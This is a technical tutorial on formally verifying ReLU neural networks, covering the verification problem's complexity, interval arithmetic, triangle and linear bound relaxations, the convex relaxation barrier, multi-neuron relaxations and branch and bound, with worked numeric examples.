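# Verifying piecewise-linear neural networks: the common form of the methods, and how far they scale to game-playing value networks

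## What it means to verify a piecewise-linear network

Verifying a trained neural network means proving by computation that it has a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input for which the property fails. The aim is the same as in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the first method, for networks with a single hidden layer, to work by Zakrzewski in 2001. Verifying larger networks became possible only around 2017, when researchers began to exploit the fact that the most common modern networks compute piecewise-linear functions. An early test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

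### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The result, z = Wh + b, contains one number for each unit, called the unit's pre-activation. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Without any ReLUs, the whole network would reduce to one matrix multiplication and one addition, however many layers it had.

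A ReLU unit has two phases. It is active when it outputs its pre-activation z, and inactive when it outputs 0. If we fix the phase of every unit, the network becomes a single affine map Tx + t. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write T as the product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros after each to keep the active rows and set the others to zero.

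This map holds only for inputs that produce those phases. An active unit requires z ≥ 0 and an inactive one z ≤ 0. With the phases of earlier units fixed, each z is a linear function of x plus a constant, so these requirements are linear inequalities on the input, and together they define a polyhedron. The input region therefore divides into finitely many polyhedra, with one such map on each. Where two polyhedra meet, their maps agree because the network's output is continuous.

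Take a network with one input x, between −2 and 2, and one hidden layer of two units:

f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − 2·max(x − 1, 0) + 1/4

Unit 1 has pre-activation x + 1 and changes phase at x = −1. Unit 2 has pre-activation x − 1 and changes phase at x = 1.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x ≤ −1 | inactive | inactive | 1/4 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | active | inactive | x + 5/4 |
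| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | active | active | 13/4 − x |

Two units have four combinations of phases, but only three occur here, because the fourth would require x to be both below −1 and above 1.

Many other layers keep the piecewise-linear form. A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Batch normalisation uses statistics of the current batch during training but fixed numbers at test time, when it is therefore affine. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, and ReLU units can compute it, since max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0). A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and the sum of two piecewise-linear functions is piecewise linear.

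Sigmoid and tanh units are not piecewise linear, because their graphs are curved. Neither is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into probabilities. When softmax is the last layer, the largest probability always belongs to the largest score, as Huchette and colleagues point out, so a question about which label comes first can be answered from the scores alone. This shortcut doesn't work for softmax inside a transformer. An attention layer uses softmax to compute weights from the input and then multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input, and no division into polyhedra makes the result linear.

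### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a bounded region C of inputs, and a property P of outputs. Verifying the network means proving that P holds for f(x) for every x in C. Bunel and colleagues allow P to be any Boolean formula over linear inequalities, such as "output 1 exceeds output 2, or output 3 stays below 5".

The standard example is robustness. Let a be an input, such as an image, that the network labels y. The region C is the box of radius ε around a, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of a by at most ε. The property is that y scores higher than every other label throughout C. For a network that scores moves in a game, the moves take the place of labels.

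Robustness is popular partly because it can be specified for any classifier without knowledge of the task. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe obtaining a specification as a key challenge. However, a robustness proof covers only one neighbourhood and may not carry over to the next. Someone must also choose the radius. A point deep inside a class should tolerate a large radius, while even a tiny one may be acceptable for a point near the boundary. The proof does not establish that the label is correct.

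Bunel and colleagues reduce every such problem to one canonical form, in which the network has a single output and the property is that this output is positive throughout C. For a simple inequality, say that a weighted sum of the outputs exceeds b, they append one linear layer that computes the sum and subtracts b. An OR of several inequalities holds when the largest of their left-over amounts is positive, which is a max-pooling unit. An AND holds when the smallest is positive, and a minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed before and after. Robustness with three labels and scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, where label 1 should win, becomes

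−max(s₂ − s₁, s₃ − s₁) > 0.

Nested formulas only need more layers of the same kind.

Verification is now an optimisation problem, because the property holds exactly when the minimum of the output over C is positive. A positive minimum is the margin by which the property holds. If the minimum is zero or less, any input that attains it is a counterexample. The two-unit network above is already in canonical form. Its minimum is 1/4, reached everywhere between −2 and −1, so the property f(x) > 0 holds with margin 1/4. The property f(x) > 1/2 is false because subtracting 1/2 from the output lowers the minimum to −1/4, and x = −1 is a counterexample.

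The reduction lets one procedure handle properties that earlier work had to split into separate queries, though, as Bunel and colleagues acknowledge, it makes no problem easier. A verifier rarely needs the exact minimum, because any lower bound above zero proves the property and any input with an output of zero or less disproves it.

### Proofs, tests and failed searches

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true property and refutes every false one. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the minimum, and if that bound is negative but the true minimum is positive, they can only answer "unknown". A complete verifier may also answer "unknown" if it reaches a time limit.

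Testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs from a region that contains infinitely many. An adversarial attack is a test that searches for a counterexample. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, moves an input step by step in the direction that lowers the margin, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. Testing and attacks can refute a property but cannot prove one. Bunel and colleagues classify methods that can only refute as unsound, which is fair if someone treats an unsuccessful search as a proof.

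A network can pass strong attacks and still violate the property, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) shows with networks trained to contain planted counterexamples that such attacks fail to find. Of its 26 models, 22 had at least seven counterexamples that no attack in the study found, and these tended to lie very close to the decision boundary. Because the networks are synthetic, they do not show how often ordinary training leaves such inputs behind.

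Their main use is to catch faulty verifiers, since a program can implement a sound method incorrectly. On most benchmarks, when no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether a claimed proof is right. The developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed a version of the benchmark for the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every instance in this version has a counterexample, so an answer of "proved" probably means the verifier has a bug.

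### Why the problem is hard

Finding the minimum is difficult because the phases are unknown. If every phase is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, in which a linear function is minimised subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A verifier can determine the phases of some units with little computation by finding lower and upper bounds on each pre-activation over C. If both bounds have the same sign, the unit's phase is known. If they have opposite signs, the unit is unstable. On the interval from −2 to 2, the pre-activations of the small network run from −1 to 3 and from −3 to 1, so both units are unstable. On the interval from 0 to 1/2, unit 1 is always active and unit 2 is always inactive, so f is a straight line whose minimum is at an endpoint.

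With k unstable units there are up to 2^k combinations of phases, each with its own linear program. Each of the 45 networks in the ACAS Xu prototype has 300 ReLU units, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations are empty, as the fourth was in the small network. Each unit in the first layer cuts the input space along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes in d dimensions make at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, fewer than the 2^3 = 8 combinations of phases. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so each layer can cut an existing piece into at most about 2.4 million parts, and the whole network has at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces. That is a tiny fraction of 2^300 but still too many to enumerate.

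A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid the enumeration in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A "yes" answer here means that a counterexample exists, and a "no" answer means that the property holds. Nobody knows of a certificate for the "no" answer that is always short.

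The proof translates a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by OR, and the problem is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

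which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and equals 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU caps the sum, so three true literals count for no more than one. The last layer adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the output reaches m exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, so a verifier that can decide whether the output reaches m has solved 3-SAT.

One gap remains, because a network accepts every number between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found that these units exclude nothing. The contradictory formula "X and not X" makes the damage visible. With each literal repeated three times to fill its clause, the input x = 1/2 brings both clauses to 1, and the network appears to satisfy a formula that nothing can satisfy. Sälzer and Lange substituted the expression

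max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and required it to be zero.

They also repaired the other half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that its number of digits stays manageable. Sälzer and Lange used the list of phases instead, which leaves only a linear program to check. The theorem still holds, and they also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

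Verification remains hard in the worst case even for simple networks and small input regions. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), one hidden layer and one output are enough to make verification hard over any region that contains an open set, however small.

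Having few inputs makes verification easier, up to a point. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of linear pieces grows at most in proportion to n^(hd), which is manageable when h and d are both small. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that enumerating the pieces is then essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth is not fixed. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. In an example from Huchette and colleagues, L layers of four units each fold the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag with 4^L straight pieces.

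### What a worst-case result implies for one network

Under standard assumptions, these theorems rule out a verifier that is fast on every network. They give no lower bound for any particular network. The networks in the proofs were built to encode logic formulas, not trained.

In the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) argues that such networks are hard to verify even when their weights are not exact. An adversary first chooses a network, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, then shifts every weight and bias. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all networks treated this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The proof starts from formulas with m clauses, where either some assignment satisfies every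 clause or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. In the resulting network, the distance between the worst output and the threshold grows in proportion to m, while the total effect of the noise grows more slowly, and the chance that noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). The adversary still picks the starting network, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

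For trained networks, the evidence has to come from running verifiers on them. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks despite the 2^300 combinations, because many ReLU units turned out during the search not to matter. The size of the region made a large difference. Their robustness paper reports that the same tool could handle several hundred units when the property concerned a small box around one input, since the box fixed most phases in advance. The limit was a few dozen units when the property compared all pairs of nearby inputs across a wide region, which also requires two copies of the network.

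Difficulty varied even within a single network. The robustness paper takes one ACAS Xu network and five inputs and tests whether any output score can change by as much as a set tolerance when the input moves by at most 0.018. At one input, the tool needed between 400 and 480 seconds on one machine for each of three tolerances. At another, it found a counterexample to the tolerance 0.01 in 5 seconds, took 7,548 seconds to find one for 0.02, and needed 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours, to prove 0.03. The largest possible change at that input therefore lies between 0.02 and 0.03, so both slow queries had a threshold close to the true extreme, where loose bounds do little to decide a query. A close threshold cannot fully explain the slow times, though, because at a third input the largest change lay between 0.01 and 0.02, and the proof for 0.02 took only 774 seconds.

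## How to bound a network's output without splitting the problem

An incomplete verifier bounds the output without determining the phases of the unstable units. It replaces the network's equations with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every combination of values the network can produce and possibly others. The minimum over the relaxation is never above the network's true minimum, so it is always a valid lower bound, but it may be too low to prove the desired property.

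Each method below runs on the same example. Write relu(z) for max(z, 0), and let

y = relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x), with x between −4 and 4.

The property to prove is y > −2. The three units have outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, and all of them are unstable:

| Unit | Pre-activation z | Lower bound l | Upper bound u | Weight in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | x − 1 | −5 | 3 | 2 |
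| 3 | x | −4 | 4 | −1 |

The output is |x − 1| − 1, which equals −x below x = 1 and x − 2 above it. Its minimum is −1, at x = 1, so the property is true with a margin of 1.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs h of a linear layer lie between the vectors l and u. A weighted sum is smallest when each positive weight meets its smallest input and each negative weight its largest, so the layer's outputs z = Wh + b satisfy

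W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A ReLU turns the bounds l and u on its pre-activation into relu(l) and relu(u). The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 4, h₂ between 0 and 3, and h₃ between 0 and 4. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds the output between 0 + 2·0 − 4 = −4 and 4 + 2·3 − 0 = 10, while the true output stays between −1 and 4. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic ignores that all three units depend on the same x. An output of −4 would require h₃ = 4, which happens only at x = 4, and h₂ = 0, which happens only for x ≤ 1.

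### Linear constraints for each unit

A linear program can keep x common to all the units. The equations of the linear layers already have the right form, so only the equation h = relu(z) needs replacing. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out the constraints that Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, uses for an unstable unit:

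h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u.

Reluplex adds the negation of the property, here y ≤ −2, and checks whether any assignment satisfies all the constraints. If none does, the property holds. In the example, x = 1 with h₁ = h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 4 satisfies them all, so the check is inconclusive. The lowest y that the constraints allow is −4, the same as with intervals, because h₃ has a negative weight and its only upper bound is the constant u.

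These constraints give tighter bounds when the weights are positive. The network −x + 2·relu(x − 1) computes the same V. Interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −4, but a linear program finds the exact minimum of −1 using only h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x − 1.

The triangle relaxation keeps the two lower constraints and replaces the upper one with

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The new line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. Together with the two lower constraints, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is the origin. This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation of a single unit that uses only its own pre-activation can be tighter. It is also called the Planet relaxation, after the verifier in which Ehlers introduced it. Bunel and colleagues point out that the new constraint implies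 h ≤ u, because the fraction (z − l)/(u − l) never exceeds 1.

For unit 3 the constraint reads h₃ ≤ (x + 4)/2, and the linear program minimises

relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 1) − (x + 4)/2.

The minimum is −2.5, at x = 1, where the relaxation lets h₃ reach 2.5 while the real unit outputs 1. The bound has improved by 1.5 but is still 0.5 below −2.

The numbers of variables and constraints in the program are proportional to the number of units, and a solver can handle it in polynomial time. This is fast enough for one bound on a small network. Long running times come from the many bounds that a verifier must compute before it reaches the output.

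### The big-M encoding

The triangle also arises from an exact formulation of the problem. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and Tedrake encode each unstable unit with a variable δ that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 0, the third constraint forces h to 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h = z and z ≥ 0. This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that switches a constraint off in the phase where it should not apply. Here, the bounds u and −l serve as M.

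With these constraints, a mixed-integer solver finds the true minimum of −1, though in the worst case it takes exponential time. Now drop integrality and let δ take any value from 0 to 1. Multiply h ≤ uδ by −l, multiply h ≤ z − l(1 − δ) by u, and add them. Both multipliers are positive because the unit is unstable. The terms in δ cancel, and what remains is

(u − l)h ≤ u(z − l),

which is the upper side of the triangle. Nothing is lost in the other direction either. For any point of the triangle, δ = h/u lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies every constraint. With the same l and u, the relaxed encoding and the triangle relaxation therefore allow exactly the same values of z and h. In the example, the relaxed program stops at x = 1 with h₃ = 2.5 and δ₃ = 5/8, a unit that is five-eighths active.

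### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation avoids the linear program. It keeps one lower and one upper line for each unstable unit:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the triangle's upper side. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen. A stable unit needs no relaxation, because its output is either always 0 or always z.

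*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation step by step, working backward from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To bound it from below, the verifier substitutes the lower line for every unit with a positive weight and the upper line for every unit with a negative weight. This gives a weighted sum of pre-activations plus a constant. Each pre-activation is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so the verifier substitutes that sum exactly, then repeats both steps until only the input remains. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below the network's output throughout the box. Its minimum is easy to compute because it occurs with each input coordinate at one end of its range.

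For the example, one round of substitution gives

y ≥ −α₁x + 2α₂(x − 1) − (x + 4)/2 = (2α₂ − α₁ − 1/2)x − 2α₂ − 2.

The bound depends heavily on the slopes:

| α₁ | α₂ | Lower line for y | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −x/2 − 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −3x/2 − 2 | −8 |
| 1 | 1 | x/2 − 4 | −6 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | −x/4 − 11/4 | −3.75 |
| 0 | 1/4 | −5/2 | −2.5 |

Several published methods differ mainly in how they choose α. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), which produces the fourth row. CROWN and DeepPoly, two names for the same analysis, choose 0 or 1 for each unit based on its l and u. They usually choose the slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, so α is 0 when u is smaller than −l. This rule assigns 0 to unit 2 but doesn't determine the slope for unit 1, where both choices leave the same area, and the wrong choice lowers the bound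 from −4 to −8. Three of the five rows give bounds no better than interval arithmetic's, and two of those three are worse.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as parameters to optimise. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the problem as maximising, over all permitted slopes, the minimum of the lower line over the input box. Their tool, Luna, starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by projected gradient descent, the same kind of search that attacks use on inputs. After each step it moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Because every slope in that range gives a valid bound, the search can stop at any time without endangering soundness.

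The search starts from the first row, where the lower line is smallest at x = 4. A small increase in α₂ raises the bound by six times that amount, while an increase in α₁ lowers it, so the search raises α₂ and the projection holds α₁ at 0. Once α₂ passes 1/4, the line tilts the other way, its minimum jumps to x = −4, and further increases make the bound worse, so the best value is −2.5. With the same l and u, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation, because αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower limits, 0 and z.

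Wong and Kolter used linear-programming duality to derive the same backward pass. Every minimisation linear program has a dual maximisation program, and any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter choose a feasible point with a simple rule, so they get a bound without solving the dual. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this rule coincides with layer-by-layer substitution of lines, and that particular slopes turn it into Fast-Lin or CROWN.

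According to Li and colleagues, the backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, and a graphics processor can run it for many input regions at once. Optimising the slopes multiplies this time by the number of steps, since Luna repeats the whole pass at each one. These programs also compute in floating-point arithmetic, so their bounds are sound only up to rounding error, as LeCates and Wu acknowledge for Luna and its competitors.

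The property y > −2 is true, but none of the four methods proves it. The triangle relaxation reaches −2.5 at x = 1, where the network's actual output is −1, which satisfies the property. Optimising the slopes in α-CROWN for longer does not change the answer from "unknown".

### Why the intermediate bounds matter

The upper side of the triangle depends on l and u, so every method except interval arithmetic needs bounds on the pre-activations before it can relax a unit. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −lu/(u − l). Doubling both l and u doubles this error. If a verifier had only the bounds −8 and 8 for unit 3, the triangle relaxation would give −4.5 for the example instead of −2.5.

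Interval arithmetic bounds the first hidden layer's pre-activations exactly over a box, because they are linear functions of the input. In later layers, its bounds can be loose. Suppose a unit there has pre-activation y + 3. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 13, so the unit looks unstable. The triangle relaxation of the earlier units gives bounds of 0.5 and 8, so the unit is always active and the verifier can pass its value on exactly. Tighter bounds eliminate some triangles and shrink the rest.

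Getting such bounds means solving a smaller bounding problem for every unit. Bunel and colleagues describe the most thorough method, which Planet uses. After adding the constraints for the first layers, the verifier minimises and maximises each pre-activation in the next layer before building that layer's triangles. This takes two linear programs per unit, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of units. In linear bound propagation, the verifier instead runs a backward pass from each hidden layer to the input, with one row of coefficients for each unit to be bounded.

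Luna saves some of this work by first running interval arithmetic on the whole network and skipping the backward pass for any layer where the intervals already fix every phase. In the other layers, it runs the pass only for the unstable units. CROWN-IBP, a faster variant, uses the interval bounds for all intermediate layers and runs a single backward pass from the output, which makes the final bound looser. α-CROWN can optimise the slopes used for intermediate bounds as well as those used for the output. The slopes that give the best lower bound on a unit may not give its best upper bound, so Luna stores separate values for the two.

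### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues tested whether bounds are loose mainly because of poor slopes and poor intermediate bounds, which more computing power would fix. They computed the best bound that the triangle relaxation can give by solving the linear programs exactly for every intermediate bound as well as for the output. The experiments ran on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time in total.

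They also proved that the best convex relaxation of each layer's activation function, taken on its own, gives the same bound as the dual of that relaxation and the dual of the original problem, in which the ReLUs are not relaxed. No method they covered, from Fast-Lin to the dual approaches, can give a tighter bound. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

Some of the results are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each that classifies handwritten digits. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound by proving images safe.

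| Training | ε | Attack, lower bound | Mixed-integer solver, range | Triangle relaxation, upper bound | Wong and Kolter's pass, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, solving every linear program exactly lowers the upper bound by about 10 percentage points. The mixed-integer solver, which hit its 3,600-second time limit on some images, lowers it by another 27 points. So even on this small network, at least 27 percent of the test images are provably safe, but no triangle-based method can prove them safe.

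The last row differs sharply because its network was trained to minimise the verifier's own bound. The relaxation is nearly tight on this network, and the mixed-integer solver settles every image in time. However, the network is less accurate. It misclassifies 4.09 percent of unaltered test images, against 2.05 percent for the ordinary one, and the version trained with ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39.22 percent. The severity of the barrier therefore depends on the network being verified, and someone verifying a finished network cannot change how it was trained.

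A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could prove safe around individual images. It covered only ten images per dataset because each one took so much computation. For the digit networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the proved radius was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded. Some of that gap may exist because the attack doesn't always find the nearest counterexample.

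### The same function in different networks

The bound on the example network is looser than it needs to be. For every x, relu(−x) − relu(x) equals −x, so units 1 and 3 together compute a straight line. The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately, so it allows h₃ to be too large without a matching increase in h₁. Rewriting the network as relu(x − 1) + relu(1 − x) − 1 leaves the function unchanged, and then even interval arithmetic proves the property, because each ReLU is at least 0 and the output is therefore at least −1.

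So the question arises which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call an analysis precise if it returns the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For piecewise-linear functions of one input, they proved the following:

- Interval arithmetic can be precise for every function that only rises or only falls. An earlier result rules out |x|, whose direction changes at 0, and the same reasoning applies to the V in the example. The rewritten network gives the exact minimum on the box from −4 to 4, but its upper bound is 7 where the true maximum is 4.
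- Linear bound propagation with all lower slopes fixed at 0 can also be precise for every convex function, a function whose slope never decreases. For the V there is exactly one suitable network of the form they consider, and it is the rewritten one.
- The triangle relaxation can be precise for the same convex functions with far more networks. At each point where the slope changes, the ReLU may open to the left or to the right, so the number of suitable networks doubles with every such point.
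- Joint constraints on all the units of one layer make every piecewise-linear function of one input possible.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation can give loose bounds even for a function as simple as the maximum. The larger of two numbers p and q, each between 0 and 1, can be computed as q + relu(p − q). The relaxation allows relu(p − q) to reach (p − q + 1)/2, so at p = q = 1 the output can reach 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network that computes max(p, q) is imprecise under the triangle relaxation on some box, so rewriting the network cannot eliminate the problem.

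In their proof, they consider a neighbourhood of a point where p = q, small enough that every unit either keeps its phase or changes it exactly on the line p = q. They can then replace the whole network, however deep, with a linear function plus a multiple of relu(p − q), without loosening the analysis. Requiring the result to equal max(p, q) fixes the remaining weights, which gives the network above and its bound of 3/2.

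This failure is surprising, because max(p, q) never decreases when p or q increases, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives both exact bounds. The error can still be small. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network on which even interval arithmetic comes within any chosen distance of the function's exact bounds. The theorem only shows that such a network exists, though, and a verifier has to bound whatever network it is given.

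### Constraining several quantities jointly

One reply to the barrier is to relax a unit together with its separate inputs. The triangle describes relu(p − q) only through the difference p − q. Described in terms of p and q, the unit satisfies two stronger constraints on the box from 0 to 1:

relu(p − q) ≤ p and relu(p − q) ≤ 1 − q.

Averaging the two inequalities gives the triangle's upper side. Adding q to both sides of the second gives q + relu(p − q) ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum and tighter than the triangle relaxation's bound.

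Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived all the constraints of this kind for a unit whose inputs lie in a box. They proved that the resulting relaxation is the tightest possible for such a unit, and that its advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. However, the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The mixed-integer counterpart has the same problem: according to Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, the tightest encoding of a ReLU with n non-zero weights needs 2^n constraints of its main type, or about 10^15 for a unit with 50 inputs.

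A solver doesn't have to list all the constraints. Given a proposed point, the method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues finds the constraint that the point violates most, or establishes that it violates none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A linear program can therefore start with the triangle and add constraints as needed. They also built a propagation method that replaces a unit's upper line with one of the new constraints where this helps. On their test networks, it verified more images than the best possible triangle-based method. The new constraints don't change the result for the example with x, because each unit there has only one input, and the tightest relaxation over one input is the triangle.

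What the example needs is a constraint that links units 1 and 3. The relaxation k-ReLU, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes joint constraints for groups of up to k unstable units in the same layer. The values of units 1 and 3 satisfy h₁ − h₃ = −x for every input, and an equation that holds at every point of a set also holds throughout its convex hull. A joint relaxation of the pair therefore keeps the equation, and the output satisfies

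y = −x + 2h₂ ≥ −x + 2·relu(x − 1) ≥ −1.

This gives the exact minimum and so proves the property. The gain depends on using the fact that the two pre-activations are x and −x. If the relaxation let them vary independently over a box, the joint hull would be just two separate triangles. Salman and colleagues list this loss of correlation within a layer among the causes of the barrier.

Joint constraints take more computation to derive and to solve, and the number of groups grows quickly. A layer with 200 unstable units has 19,900 pairs. Grouping also doesn't help when the difficulty comes from a single unit. The network q + relu(p − q) has only one ReLU, so k-ReLU has no others to group it with and uses the triangle relaxation.

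Suppose that cost were no object, and a verifier could compute the convex hull of an entire layer at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this would still not give exact bounds for every network. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with the outputs

v₁ = relu(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and v₂ = relu(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

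The rest of the network computes |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives v = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives v = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the final output is 0. The actual first layer never produces (1, 1), because when both units are active their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1, but no convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time can give a lower bound above 0, because constraints on later layers cannot remove a point that the first layer's relaxation includes.

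Mao and colleagues showed that the error can be arbitrarily large and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. The same limit applies to sigmoid and tanh networks. So convexity itself limits how accurate the bounds can be, in addition to the limit that comes from treating units separately.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless proved that every piecewise-linear function can be computed by a network that some layer-by-layer joint relaxation bounds exactly, and that adding polynomially many ReLU units is enough to convert a given network into one. The triangle relaxation lacks this property even for max(p, q), because it cannot exactly bound any network that computes that function. They also obtain exact bounds without changing the network by dividing the input region into convex pieces, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-unit ones.

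## Branch and bound as the common form of complete verifiers

When its first bound is too low to prove the property, a complete verifier divides the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and divides again wherever the bound is still too low. Land and Doig introduced this method, called branch and bound, in 1960 for optimisation with integer variables. Bunel and colleagues showed that several neural network verifiers use it, although these verifiers were originally described in quite different terms.

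### The algorithm

The algorithm works on a network in canonical form, whose single output should be positive throughout the region. It keeps a list of subproblems, each with a lower bound on its output, and a record of the lowest output found so far at an actual input. The record is an upper bound on the minimum, because the network really produces that value. At the start, the list contains only the whole problem and the record is infinite. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

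1. Pick a subproblem and remove it from the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it.
3. For each part, compute a lower bound from a relaxation, and run the network on one or more inputs from the part.
4. If one of those outputs is below the record, lower the record to it and delete every subproblem whose bound lies above the new record.
5. Put the part on the list if its lower bound is below the record, and discard it otherwise.

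The run ends when the record and the lowest bound on the list differ by less than a chosen ε, so the record is then within ε of the minimum.

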